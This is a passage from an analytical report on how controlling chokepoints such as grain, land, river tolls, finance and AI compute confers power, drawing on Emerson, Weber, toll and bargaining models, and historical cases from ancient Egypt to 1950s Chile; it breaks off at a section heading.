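# Control of Chokepoints as a Source of Power, from Land to Artificial Intelligence

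## What is a chokepoint, and why does holding one give power?

In its older sense, a chokepoint is a narrow passage that traffic cannot easily avoid, such as the Suez Canal or the Strait of Hormuz. Writers on politics and economics now use the word for anything that many people need and only a few control, such as farmland, a payment network or the factories that make advanced computer chips. Whoever controls a chokepoint can set terms for everyone who needs it. People have long asked how much political power comes from such control, and artificial intelligence (AI) has given them a new reason to ask.

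Chapter 47 of *Genesis*, in the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' edition, is scripture, not a record of events, but it shows how holding a chokepoint gives power. Famine grips Egypt and Canaan while Joseph, Pharaoh's minister, controls the grain. The Egyptians buy it with money until the money runs out, then trade their horses, sheep, cattle and donkeys for it. The next year they have only their land and their own bodies left, and they offer both. Joseph takes the land for Pharaoh, gives the people seed, and fixes a permanent levy of a fifth of every harvest. The Egyptians thank him for saving their lives, having given up their freedom for the same grain they first bought with money.

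Joseph controlled a chokepoint, which is a resource, passage or function that many need, few control and none can easily replace. Its holder is the person, firm, group or state that can grant or refuse access to it.

Something similar may have happened in Egypt between roughly 2160 and 2055 BC, when the central state had fragmented and a governor named Ankhtifi ruled three southern districts. A reference entry from EBSCO attributes the famines of those years more to the collapse of an administration that could redistribute grain than to a total absence of food. Ankhtifi stated that he let grain ships pass through his territory, with exceptions, but his word is weak evidence. *'I Am the Champion Who Has No Peer!'* (Hammer, 2024) explains that Egyptian tomb texts present the owner's ideal self, and that Ankhtifi's is unusually boastful even for the genre. At most, his claim shows that a local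 ruler thought control over passing grain was worth bragging about.

### Power as other people's dependence

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this for the age of AI, defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even against resistance. Their definition is broader because it doesn't require a relationship with another person whose will might have to give way. It therefore also covers an actor who gets what it wants without opposition or help, which could become important if machines come to do most of the work.

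Neither definition explains where power comes from. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) offers an explanation that fits chokepoints closely. Emerson thought that calling someone powerful was empty without saying over whom, because power belongs to a relation and not to a person. In his account, the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A can provide, and shrinks as it becomes easier for B to get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of doing so. B's outside option is the best B can do without A. Emerson specified only the direction of these effects and left how need and alternatives combine as an empirical question.

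One of Emerson's examples is a lending agency surrounded by people who want to build homes. Each builder needs the lender badly, but the lender can do without any particular builder. This gives the lender the advantage over each of them, even if none is poor or weak in other respects. He also saw that such a position is fragile, because every builder would welcome a second lender.

Pharaoh also depended on the Egyptians. He needed people to work his new land, as they pointed out when they asked for seed so that the fields would not go to waste. The text gives no reason for setting the levy at a fifth, but on Emerson's principle, a holder who needs cultivators has a reason to leave them enough to live on. Much of the later argument about AI concerns what happens to that restraint when the holder no longer needs the cultivators.

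Emerson listed four ways an unequal relationship can move back towards balance. The weaker party can want the thing less, or find another source. It can get the stronger party to value something it offers in return, which for Emerson usually meant status. Or the weaker parties can combine, so that the stronger one faces a single opponent. Starving Egyptians could do little of this. They couldn't reduce their need for food for long, and they couldn't turn to Canaan, which was hungry too. Combining might have worked, but mostly if they had been willing and able to break into the granary.

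### When a chokepoint works and when it fails

The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* defines chokepoints as concentrated points of passage or dependency where disruption spreads far beyond its source, and adds that not every vulnerability qualifies. Its six categories range from sea straits and pipelines to chip manufacturing, cloud platforms and the dollar, and one of them is climate and water. A drought at the Panama Canal disrupts distant shipping, but nobody can offer to end the drought in exchange for obedience. An account of power therefore has to include someone who can grant or refuse access, as well as the disruption itself.

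A chokepoint gives its holder power only if five conditions are met at once: people need the thing, control over it is concentrated, substitutes are poor or slow, the holder can refuse access, and the holder can defend the position. Each condition can fail while the others are still met.

Need is the easiest condition to overlook, because it can disappear while the holder still owns the same things. If harvests had been good, Pharaoh could have had just as much grain in Joseph's granary, but no farmer would have given up a field for it.

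Lending is no longer concentrated once a second lender opens. A builder turned away by one can go to the other, so neither lender can demand much. But lenders can restore the concentration by colluding. Weber mentions a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel, which would again leave builders with effectively one lender.

Substitutes limit how much the holder of a chokepoint can charge. Another of Weber's examples is a Bedouin chief who levies contributions from the caravans that pass his stronghold. If a second track takes two days longer, the chief can charge a merchant little more than the two extra days would cost. A substitute must be available soon enough as well as good enough. New fields would have fed the Egyptians eventually, but hungry families could not wait months for a crop to grow.

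A chokepoint gives its holder little power over people the holder cannot refuse. In Genesis, the priests lived through the same famine under the same ruler as their neighbours, but they alone kept their land. Pharaoh gave them a fixed allowance of food, so Joseph had nothing to withhold from them. Laws that require a company to serve every customer on published terms work in much the same way. The company still controls the bottleneck but loses most of its ability to bargain with it.

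Holding a chokepoint also depends on being able to defend it. Egypt's kings had once monopolised certain resources, but Hammer reports that local rulers came to control them when the central state broke up. The resources were still just as necessary, but the crown could no longer keep others from taking them.

All five conditions come in degrees, so the concept has no sharp boundary. It still helps to distinguish a chokepoint from two things that resemble it.

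Wealth is also a source of power, but it works only on people who are willing to sell, and spending uses it up. Some of the Egyptians were presumably rich when the famine began, and their money bought grain until it ran out. The holder of a chokepoint can threaten to refuse access without using up much, and can make the same threat again next year. Emerson left possessions such as wealth out of his general theory for a related reason: what gives a person leverage in one relationship may give none in another.

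A chokepoint differs from an ordinary monopoly because going without is ruinous, which lets the holder demand things other than money. The owner of a town's only cinema can charge a lot for a ticket, but people who dislike the price can stay home. A chokepoint doesn't require a single seller, since three or four are enough if they act alike. Weber distinguished a monopolist's power to dictate the terms of exchange from authority, which begins only when one side gives orders and the other obeys them because they are orders, whatever their content. But he thought the first shades into the second, with many steps "between mere indebtedness and debt slavery". In Genesis, the Egyptians give up their money, then their livestock, and finally their land and freedom in exchange for grain, all within about two years.

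### Five kinds of chokepoint and Mann's four sources

The historical cases fall roughly into five kinds: land, surplus (output beyond what producers need to live and keep producing), infrastructure, information and force. The best-known general scheme of power instead has four categories. In *The Sources of Social Power*, a multi-volume history, Mann argues that societies form around four partly independent sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature yields. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* summarises military power as organised physical violence and political power as the regulation of a territory.

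Mann treats military and political power as separate, though many theorists would combine them. Domhoff sets out Mann's historical reasons: the first states had little or no military capability, most later states did not control every armed force on their territory, armies outside state control have made their own conquests, and even an official army is separate enough from the government to overthrow it.

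| Kind of chokepoint | What the holder can refuse | Nearest source in Mann's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A place to live and grow food | Economic |
| Surplus | Stored food or goods | Economic |
| Infrastructure | Passage, connection or payment | Economic, often with political backing |
| Information | Facts, or a way to reach other people | Ideological, but only in part |
| Force | Protection, or restraint from attack | Military |

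The match is only approximate. Information overlaps with ideology but isn't the same thing, because a company can decide which news people see without giving them anything to believe in. Political power has no row of its own and mostly enters through the other kinds, as when a land title or a licence gives its holder the legal right to turn people away. One could fairly object that courts and regulation are a chokepoint in their own right, since Domhoff stresses that people badly need someone to lay down rules and settle disputes, and that no other network can supply this for long.

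Mann argues that no single source of power can determine the overall structure of a society. Domhoff adds that holders can convert one kind of power into another, such as money into political influence or religious standing into an army. If both are right, controlling a single chokepoint rarely decides who rules, and much depends on what other kinds of power the holder can gain from it. Mann also distinguishes power over other people from power that people gain by cooperating, and he finds both in most relationships. Joseph's granary involved both, since its grain kept the Egyptians alive but they gave up their freedom to get it.

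### The holder's helpers

The holder of a chokepoint is almost never one person. Weber's Bedouin chief needs followers to make a caravan pay his tax, and Weber thought that anyone who rules a considerable number of people normally needs a staff. He considered the bond between a chief and his staff relatively unstable if it rested only on material interest, and he expected rulers to also cultivate a belief that their rule was legitimate.

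By Emerson's principle, the followers have power over the chief because he depends on them. A royal granary needs guards and clerks, and if the guards open its doors, Pharaoh loses his hold on the country. In practice, many people hold a chokepoint jointly, including some who own no part of it, because each of them could help open it. In Emerson's own example, a university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor.

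This report therefore defines power concentration as a fall in the number of people whose consent or cooperation is needed for decisions that affect many. If Pharaoh replaced a hundred guards with one very good lock, power would become more concentrated even though no property changed owners. Weber remarked in passing that a single individual could conceivably have the chief's kind of control without any staff, but in 1922 this was a minor exception to the normal case.

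### The question about AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out multi-step tasks, operating software or other tools with little supervision. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run.

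Advanced AI might let a very small group control far more than any group before it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its January 2026 guidance for those models that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. Workers could lose their leverage in the same way, since a strike achieves little against an employer who does not need the strikers. Meanwhile, power would come to depend on AI systems and their inputs, and control of these is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The outcome they fear most is that a few people permanently disempower the majority. The claim, then, is that AI would become a chokepoint that nearly everyone needs, with hardly any helpers in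 a position to open it. Every part of this claim is open to doubt. Machines may replace soldiers and workers less completely than the argument requires, open-weight models may give everyone else a tolerable alternative, and governments may forbid the holders to refuse access. The holders may also still depend on people, though different ones, such as the engineers who maintain the models and the crews who keep the power stations running.

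## How much power does a chokepoint give?

A chokepoint can give its holder a lot of power or hardly any, depending on what people could do without it. Four simple models show which changes to a chokepoint affect that power most. Their numbers are invented, so they can't show how much power any real holder has.

### The next-best route

Suppose sending goods through a mountain pass is worth 100 to a merchant, and the best other route is worth 70 after allowing for the extra time and trouble. The owner of the pass can charge at most 30, because at a price of 31 the merchant would keep only 69 and would do better going round. The owner's power depends on the difference in value between the two routes, however valuable the pass is.

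The owner may get less than 30, because turning the merchant away earns the owner nothing. A merchant who bargains well might pay only 15. A small merchant among thousands will probably pay closer to 30, for the same reason that Emerson's lender had more power than each builder.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use the same gap to define one state's power over foreign firms and governments. The coercing state, or hegemon, controls something foreigners need, such as a payment system, and threatens to cut them off unless they do what it wants. It can't demand anything that would hurt a target more than losing access would. A government that would lose 30 by being cut off might, instead of handing over money, agree to a trade restriction or a political concession that harms it by less than 30.

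A holder can widen the gap by improving the chokepoint or by making the alternative worse. If the owner improves the pass so that it is worth 120, the most the owner can charge rises from 30 to 50, and the merchant still keeps at least 70. If the owner damages the other route so that it is worth only 40, the maximum charge rises to 60 and the merchant may keep only 40. The hegemon in Clayton and colleagues' model has reason to do both. It can subsidise its exports to attract customers and demand that they use less of what they make at home.

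*In het kielzog van moderne markten* (Weststrate 2007), a history of trade on the lower Rhine and its branches, describes a dispute between the town of Deventer, on the river IJssel, and the butter merchants of Holland. Deventer tightened its rules on butter in 1463, after Cologne's city council complained of spoiled butter and cheating over the size and weight of the casks. The merchants' ruler declared a boycott of Deventer's fairs, and the merchants tried to do business in other towns for ten years before returning in 1473. Deventer controlled enough of the shipping on the IJssel to undermine its rivals Kampen and Zutphen. But it also had a crane, efficient courts, strict quality inspection and inns that gave small loans, so the merchants had good reasons to return even without that pressure.

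### Tolls in a row and tolls side by side

Many routes have more than one holder. Whether this helps the people who use them depends on how the holders are arranged.

On a hypothetical river, 100 − P ships will sail if the total toll is P, and letting a ship through costs nothing. A single owner earns P(100 − P), which is highest at P = 50, when 50 ships sail and the owner collects 2,500.

If two owners control successive points on the river, every ship must pay both. When the upstream owner charges p and the downstream owner charges q, the upstream owner earns p(100 − p − q) and does best by setting p at half of 100 − q. The downstream owner likewise does best by setting q at half of 100 − p. Both conditions hold only when each owner charges 33.3. The total toll is then 66.7, a third of the possible ships sail, and the owners together earn 2,222. Both the shippers and the owners as a pair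 are worse off than under a single owner.

Each owner ignores the harm that a higher toll does to the other's business. If both charged 25, they would earn 1,250 each instead of 1,111. But while one charges 25, the other can charge 37.5 and earn about 1,406, so an agreement to charge 25 is hard to keep. *Tolling at a Frontier* (Levinson, 1999) describes a similar temptation for neighbouring governments that can toll each other's residents. In a single round, both choose to toll, even if taxes would have raised as much, but cooperation can last when they face each other repeatedly.

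Parallel routes have the opposite effect. If ships can choose between two equally good rivers, they will all take the cheaper one, so the owners undercut each other until the toll is close to zero.

| Arrangement | Toll at each station | Total toll per ship | Ships | Joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Two owners in a row | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| Twelve owners in a row | 7.7 | 92.3 | 7.7 | 710 |
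| Two owners side by side | near 0 | near 0 | near 100 | near 0 |

The French economist Cournot worked out the theory of tolls in a row in 1838, in a book now better known for its model of competing firms (Amir and Gama, 2025). The medieval Rhine is the standard illustration. *Tolling the Rhine in 1254* (Gardner, Gaston and Masson, 2002) counts 79 places on the river and its tributaries that collected tolls at some time between 800 and 1800. Only the emperor could grant the right to collect tolls, and emperors tended to keep the number of stations low. In 1250 there were 12 between Mainz and Cologne. In 1241 the standard toll for an average ship was 8 denarii, or about 5.4 grams of silver.

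Someone who controls the whole river can keep the total toll at 50 however many stations there are, but separate lords who each set their own toll will push it higher. Heckscher, in *The Disintegration of the Toll System*, considered tolls the greatest obstacle to medieval trade and thought they had left the great rivers no more important than artificial routes, perhaps less. Timber merchants in the eighteenth century were still objecting to the 20 tolls between Andernach and Dordrecht, according to van Prooije. After Napoleon's fall, several states again divided the Rhine's banks, and in 1815 the Congress of Vienna set up a joint commission whose tasks included keeping tolls low (Klemann 2013).

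The Rhine's history fits the theory, but a count of toll stations doesn't show whether each lord's toll responded to the others. Better evidence comes from *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009), for which observers rode along on 304 truck trips to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. At the time, the government was withdrawing over 30,000 police and soldiers from Aceh under a peace agreement. On one road, the number of checkpoints inside the province fell from about 30 per trip to between two and three. Checkpoints in neighbouring North Sumatra stayed open, and their officers began charging more.

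For every 1 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints on the route, the average bribe at checkpoints in North Sumatra rose by between 0.54 and 0.81 per cent. The rise would have been zero if bribes did not depend on the number of checkpoints, and 1 per cent if a single boss had set every bribe to keep the total the same. Olken and Barron conclude that the officers set their own prices and adjusted them to what drivers could still pay. I am more confident that the officers adjusted their prices than that they set them independently, because several of the estimates are also statistically compatible with a single boss.

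An officer's place along the road also mattered. If a completed trip is worth 100 and each officer can bargain for half of whatever is still at stake, the last officer gets 50. At the checkpoint before that, the driver knows he will have to pay 50 later, so only 50 is at stake and the officer gets 25. Olken and Barron did find higher bribes near the end of the journey. They also found that officers charged more for newer trucks and valuable cargo.

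A series of tolls does less damage when the owners bargain with users. *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* (Spulber 2016) models sellers who first offer terms for different quantities and then bargain with each buyer. Output is then the same as if one owner sold everything, and the total price is lower than one owner would charge. Without such bargaining, adding owners protects users only if users can choose between them. If twelve lords can each stop every ship and set their own toll, a merchant is worse off than if there were only one lord.

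### The last few per cent of control

Most chokepoint holders control only part of a supply. How much losing that part hurts buyers depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily they can switch between suppliers. If s is 5, a supplier that becomes 1 per cent more expensive than the others will sell about 5 per cent less relative to them.

Economists often assume that s is the same for every pair of suppliers. If s is above 1 and a buyer loses suppliers that accounted for a share w of its spending, its cost per unit is then multiplied by

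(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1)).

The first bracket is the share that remains. The exponent, which is larger when substitution is harder, turns that share into a cost.

| Share of spending lost (w) | Cost multiplier, s = 2 | Cost multiplier, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.16 |

When s is 2, a holder who goes from 50 to 90 per cent of the supply can do five times as much damage. Going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the damage by another ten, because it leaves buyers with a tenth of the alternatives they had. When s is 5, losing 99 per cent of the supply only about triples the cost.

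Clayton and colleagues use this formula as part of a larger one to estimate the power of the United States and China over other countries in 2019. They find that Chinese power comes almost entirely from goods, while finance is an important source of American power. The United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services that a country buys from abroad, and these services are hard to replace. Clayton and colleagues set s at 1.78 for finance and 6 for other goods and services. With those values, losing 90 per cent of foreign suppliers would make foreign finance about 19 times as expensive, but other imports only about 1.6 times as expensive.

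A country's total loss would be much smaller than this, because it could use its own banks more and because finance is a small part of most countries' spending. The larger formula accounts for both, but its result is still sensitive to s, which is hard to estimate. The value of 1.78 used for s is a weighted average of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. Using 1.6 would raise the multiplier from 19 to about 46, and using 2.2 would lower it to about 7. The ranking of finance above goods seems to me much more reliable than any particular number.

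By the same arithmetic, a small competitor can greatly reduce a large holder's power. If s is 2, a rival that grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the market cuts the large holder's multiplier from 100 to 10. The rival gains little power, since losing a supplier with 10 per cent of the market raises costs by only 11 per cent. Clayton and colleagues conclude that another provider with a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy resist much of the American coalition's pressure without exposing it to similar pressure from the new provider.

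That conclusion depends on whether the newcomer can serve a customer who suddenly wants far more from it. The calculation keeps prices fixed, which is reasonable when the hegemon cuts off one small country. If the hegemon cut off dozens of countries at once, they would all compete for the same tenth of the market.

A hegemon therefore has a reason to hold back, because each threat encourages others to build an alternative that would weaken it. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, countries that expect coercion abandon the hegemon's financial system, and all of them end up worse off than they would be without the threat. A hegemon that credibly limits its demands keeps its customers and ends up with more power. Clayton and colleagues don't ask where in the trade network the ability to do lopsided damage comes from, but *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) does,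 and finds that trade imbalances between countries have very little to do with it.

As s falls towards 1, losing even a small share of supply becomes ruinous. An input this hard to replace can still cost almost nothing. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of the cost of the chips that need it. Whoever controls such an input can do far more damage by refusing to sell it than by raising its price. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by about 1 per cent, but withholding it can stop production completely.

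### When helpers become replaceable

Holders of a chokepoint usually need helpers, who can demand a share of the gains. Suppose a ruler has nine soldiers and can collect 100 in tribute if at least m of them cooperate. The soldiers can collect nothing without the ruler.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is one way to divide the 100. If the ten people enter a room one at a time, in random order, the person whose arrival first makes the group able to collect the tribute gets credit for the whole amount. Each person's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

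Say the ruler needs five soldiers. The ruler is equally likely to enter with anywhere from zero to nine soldiers already in the room. If there are five or more, the ruler's arrival completes the group. That happens in five of the ten cases, so the ruler's share is a half. With n soldiers, of whom the ruler needs m, the same counting gives the ruler

(n − m + 1)/(n + 1).

| Soldiers needed, out of nine | Ruler's share | Each soldier's share | Ruler's share if the soldiers bargain as one |
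|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A ruler who needs all nine is one of ten indispensable people and gets no more than a soldier does. Every soldier the ruler can do without adds a tenth to the ruler's share. When the ruler needs only one, the soldiers can raise their combined share from 0.1 to 0.5 by acting together, as Emerson would have advised. When the ruler needs none, acting together gets them nothing. (If the ruler needs all nine, they lose by combining, because they give up nine separate vetoes for one.)

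A ruler can also weaken soldiers without replacing any of them by recruiting more than the job requires. A ruler who needs five soldiers and has 99 gets 0.95. But if all 99 refused together, the ruler would get nothing.

Suppose instead that the ruler replaces all nine soldiers with machines that only one particular engineer can run. The ruler and the engineer are equally indispensable, so each gets half. The ruler's share is smaller than when any one of the nine soldiers was enough, but larger than when all nine were needed. The effect of automation on a ruler's share therefore depends on how many people the machines need, and how easily those people can be replaced, compared with the soldiers. Automation can concentrate power even if the ruler's share stays the same, because decisions that once needed several people's cooperation may now need the cooperation of only two.

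The Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit and can't predict what armed men will settle for. It also doesn't account for soldiers collecting the tribute for themselves, as some have done.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the usual measure of how few suppliers control a market. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. In an example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent give 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A single supplier scores the maximum of 10,000, and American competition authorities generally call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is just under four in the department's example.

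Albert Hirschman devised the index in 1945 to measure how far countries' trade was concentrated on a few partners. He was interested in the political power such dependence could create. Economists now use the index mostly to study competition between firms.

The HHI can mislead about power because it counts only the suppliers inside the market someone has chosen to measure. A market consisting only of the mountain pass would score 10,000, yet the owner of the pass could charge the merchant no more than 30 out of 100. The index can also understate power. If the 12 Rhine stations had collected equal revenue, a market defined as "Rhine tolls" would have scored only 833, although each station could have stopped every ship.

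Akimitsu argues that the index is informative when the market is drawn to end where substitution becomes hard. Applied this way to the AI supply chain, it gives scores from about 1,150 to 10,000. Even with a sensible boundary, a high score may only mean that one firm is better than its rivals. The index is most useful as a reason to examine what alternatives buyers have.

### What the models leave out

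None of the four models includes the time it takes to build a substitute. Clayton and colleagues' estimates describe the medium run, when buyers have had a chance to rearrange their purchases. A buyer who has just been cut off is worse off than the formula implies, and one with a decade to prepare may be much better off. But time doesn't always help. The Holland merchants spent ten years looking for a replacement for Deventer.

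Targets can also retaliate. Clayton and colleagues assume that only the hegemon can cut off supplies. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) also make a coercing state's leverage depend on how much its target imports from it and how hard those imports are to replace, but they let the target threaten retaliation. If closing the pass costs the merchant 30 but the merchant can cost the owner 25 in return, the owner has much less to gain from the threat.

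Legitimacy also affects how much power a chokepoint gives. A toll is easier to collect when people accept it as lawful than when they see it as robbery, and publicity can make a chokepoint harder to hold, even for someone well armed. Olken and Barron released early results from their study in Aceh at a press conference, and the local newspaper led with them for four days. About two weeks later, around the time of a police crackdown, the number of checkpoints there fell by more than a quarter. The timing suggests that publicity helped, although their estimates of its effect vary with the method used.

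Finally, someone can take a chokepoint by force. Weststrate describes Lobith, where the Rhine splits in two, as the most important toll station of the dukes of Guelders. In theory they could tax all the river's trade there. In 1473 Lobith fell to the duke of Cleves. Ships still had to pass it, but Guelders no longer collected the toll.

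## How did control of land and harvests create rulers?

Lobith was worth capturing because ships had no way around it. Farmland is often easier to avoid. Where good land is plentiful, a peasant who dislikes one owner's terms can clear a field elsewhere, so owning land gives little power over people. Landowners have nevertheless ruled much of the world for much of its history, which suggests that land was not their only advantage. Often they could also stop people from leaving or easily take the harvest.

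### Why landlords tied peasants down

Russian peasants were free to move before about 1550, but a hundred years later they were serfs. Russia was conquering new land during that time. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that the abundance of land was a large part of the reason peasants lost their freedom, though one might expect it to have made them more independent.

To illustrate his argument, suppose anyone can farm as much good land as they like, and a family working for itself harvests 100 sacks of grain a year. No family will work for a landowner for less than 100 sacks, and a landowner who pays 100 has nothing left. The country will therefore consist mostly of family farms, as the American North did in the nineteenth century.

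Now suppose the government wants a class that lives off the land without working it. Muscovy wanted one because it was at war for decades and could not pay enough soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them estates instead. If this class owns all the land, peasants have to work for a landowner, but they can still choose which one. Labour is scarce, so a landowner who pays 60 sacks will lose his workers to a neighbour who offers 70. The bidding continues until wages are close to 100, and the landowners again get almost nothing.

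Finally, the government forbids peasants to leave. Landowners then stop bidding for them, and each can keep whatever his peasants produce beyond what they need to live. Domar thought this surplus was large, because Russian serfs survived and even multiplied while working for themselves half the time or less.

He concluded that free land, free peasants and a landowning class that does not work cannot all exist together, though any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers. Russia had plentiful land and idle landowners, at the price of the peasants' freedom. Free peasants and idle landowners can coexist once land is scarce. As the population grows, each extra worker adds less to the harvest, until a free labourer earns little more than it costs to feed a serf. Landowners then gain nothing by owning people and can live on rent. Their peasants may leave, but only for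 another landlord who offers the same. (Automation might push wages down in a similar way without any growth in population.)

In Russia, land became a chokepoint only when the law stopped peasants from choosing their landlords. Domar noticed a trace of this in nineteenth-century Russian novels, which seldom mention how much land a character owns but often give the number of his "souls", or registered male peasants.

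### The Black Death

Domar's argument explains why landowners want serfdom. Whether they can get it depends on the government, which he left outside his model. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, Conning later built a formal version of the argument in which farming technology and the initial ownership of land also matter.

The plague that reached Europe in the late 1340s is a hard test for Domar's theory. Serfdom had been declining in western Europe by 1300, when the population was large and land was scarce, as Domar would expect. The plague then killed a large part of the population and left the survivors with far more land each. By Domar's logic, landlords should have brought serfdom back. Serfdom became harsher in eastern Europe over the following centuries, but it faded in the west.

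*Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (Naked Capitalism, 2018), a column on serfdom in Bohemia, sets out two replies to Domar. The historian Michael Postan, and later the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued that scarce labour freed the peasants, because they could move to vacant farms or find work in towns. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner denied that the ratio of land to people explained serfdom at all. The same scarcity of labour had preceded opposite outcomes in east and west, so he explained the difference by the relative strength of lords and peasants in each region.

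Domar had already conceded that his hypothesis was of little value for the years after the plague. He considered whether English landlords had switched to sheep, which need much land and few workers, but found that exports of English wool fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. His remaining guess was that the landlords could not agree, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to hire from their neighbours, while those who had lost few wanted to keep them.

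Russian landowners had the same quarrel. The great magnates favoured free movement because they could offer peasants privileges and protection, while the smaller landholders opposed it. Then Ivan the Terrible and a period of civil war broke the magnates' power, and the peasants lost their allies. The two cases suggest that scarce labour strengthens peasants' bargaining position but also gives landlords more reason to stop them bargaining, and that politics determines which effect is stronger. This is closer to Brenner's view than to Domar's. However, the explanation is easy to fit after the event, since neither Domar nor the column measures how united the landlords were.

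### Places that people could not leave

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in 1970 that states arose where geography kept people from leaving. In the Amazon basin, a defeated village could move elsewhere and live about as well as before. In Peru, mountains, desert and sea surrounded the farming valleys, so the losers of a war had to stay and pay tribute to the winners.

In Carneiro's account, the desert keeps people from leaving, as a decree does in the last step of Domar's, and this idea has some support. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) cites several later studies that find states forming where running away was harder. But *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) points out that people can't easily leave a small Pacific island either, and complex states were rare there. It adds that the Peruvian valleys grew mostly maize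 while the Amazon grew root crops, so Carneiro's comparison of the two can't separate the effect of the desert from the effect of the crop.

### A landlord who could see the vote

In Chile in the 1950s, many farm workers were *inquilinos*, who lived and worked on a landlord's estate under a long-term arrangement that often passed from parent to child. Landlords didn't need to forbid them to leave to have power over them. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) starts from the fact that many jobs are worth more to workers than anything they could get elsewhere, so an employer can threaten to fire workers unless they vote as instructed. The threat works only if the employer can find out how they voted, and Chile introduced a secret ballot in 1958.

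The reform applied to the whole country at once, so Baland and Robinson compared localities where such ties between landlords and workers were common with those where they were rare. Before the reform, places with more of these ties gave much stronger support to the right-wing parties, the traditional allies of the landed elite. Afterwards the difference disappeared. If those workers had been voting for the right out of conviction, secrecy should have changed little.

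The reform also affected the price of land. Baland and Robinson, in *The political value of land*, reasoned that a landlord who controls votes has an extra reason to hire workers and buy land, and that a secret ballot should remove it. Bengtsson (2024) reports that they collected weekly land prices from August 1956 to December 1960. According to the abstract that Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*, the reform lowered prices by about 26 per cent in the areas where inquilinos predominated. On this estimate, buyers there had been paying about a quarter of an estate's price for the votes that came with it. Some of the fall may have another cause, though, because buyers could have expected the newly free voters to support land reform or higher taxes on large estates.

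After 1958, Chilean landlords still owned the same land and could still dismiss the same workers. They lost only the ability to tell which workers had disobeyed. A holder has to be able to check whether people have obeyed in order to demand obedience in return for access, and has to be able to find the harvest in order to take a share of it.

### Crops that a ruler can find

Wheat, rice and maize ripen within a short season, and farmers have to store them to eat for the rest of the year. A tax collector who comes at the right time can find a year's food in one place, measure it, carry it away and keep it for months. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat it. It rots soon after they dig it up, and like other roots and tubers it is mostly water, which makes it heavy to move. Cereals are therefore much more appropriable, meaning that someone other than the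 producer can more easily find, seize and store them.

Farmers have sometimes chosen crops that others are less likely to take. Mayshar and colleagues retell the historian William McNeill's account of villagers along the Spanish army's route during the sixteenth-century Dutch wars. The villagers found that they could survive requisitions by leaving their potatoes in the ground, because soldiers were unwilling to dig while there was grain in the barns. In present-day Malawi, some women, particularly single women, grow bitter, toxic cassava, which takes far more work to prepare, because thieves prefer the non-bitter kind.

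The political scientist James Scott made the best-known general argument from such facts. He observed in 2017 that virtually all classical states lived on grain, and that "History records no cassava states". In an earlier book on South East Asia, he argued that states formed only in the river valleys, where people grew rice intensively, and that hill peoples stayed free by foraging and moving their plots of roots and tubers.

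Mayshar and colleagues go further than Scott and argue that taxation came before the food surplus and created it. Adam Smith, Friedrich Engels and Jared Diamond all held some version of the traditional view, that farming produced more food than farmers needed and rulers then arose to live on the surplus. Mayshar and colleagues object that before modern times, extra food usually led to a larger population, which ate it.

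A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose N families on a fixed area of land harvest 100√N sacks in total, and each family needs 10 sacks to survive. The population grows until 100 families harvest 1,000 sacks, which leaves no surplus. A ruler then starts taking a fifth of every harvest. Some families can no longer feed themselves, and the population shrinks to 64. The remaining families have more land each and harvest 800 sacks. The ruler takes 160 and they keep 640, exactly 10 per family. The ruler now has a permanent income, even though there was no surplus before he began taking a share. He could not have taken that share if the crop had been cassava.

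### Testing grain against fertile land

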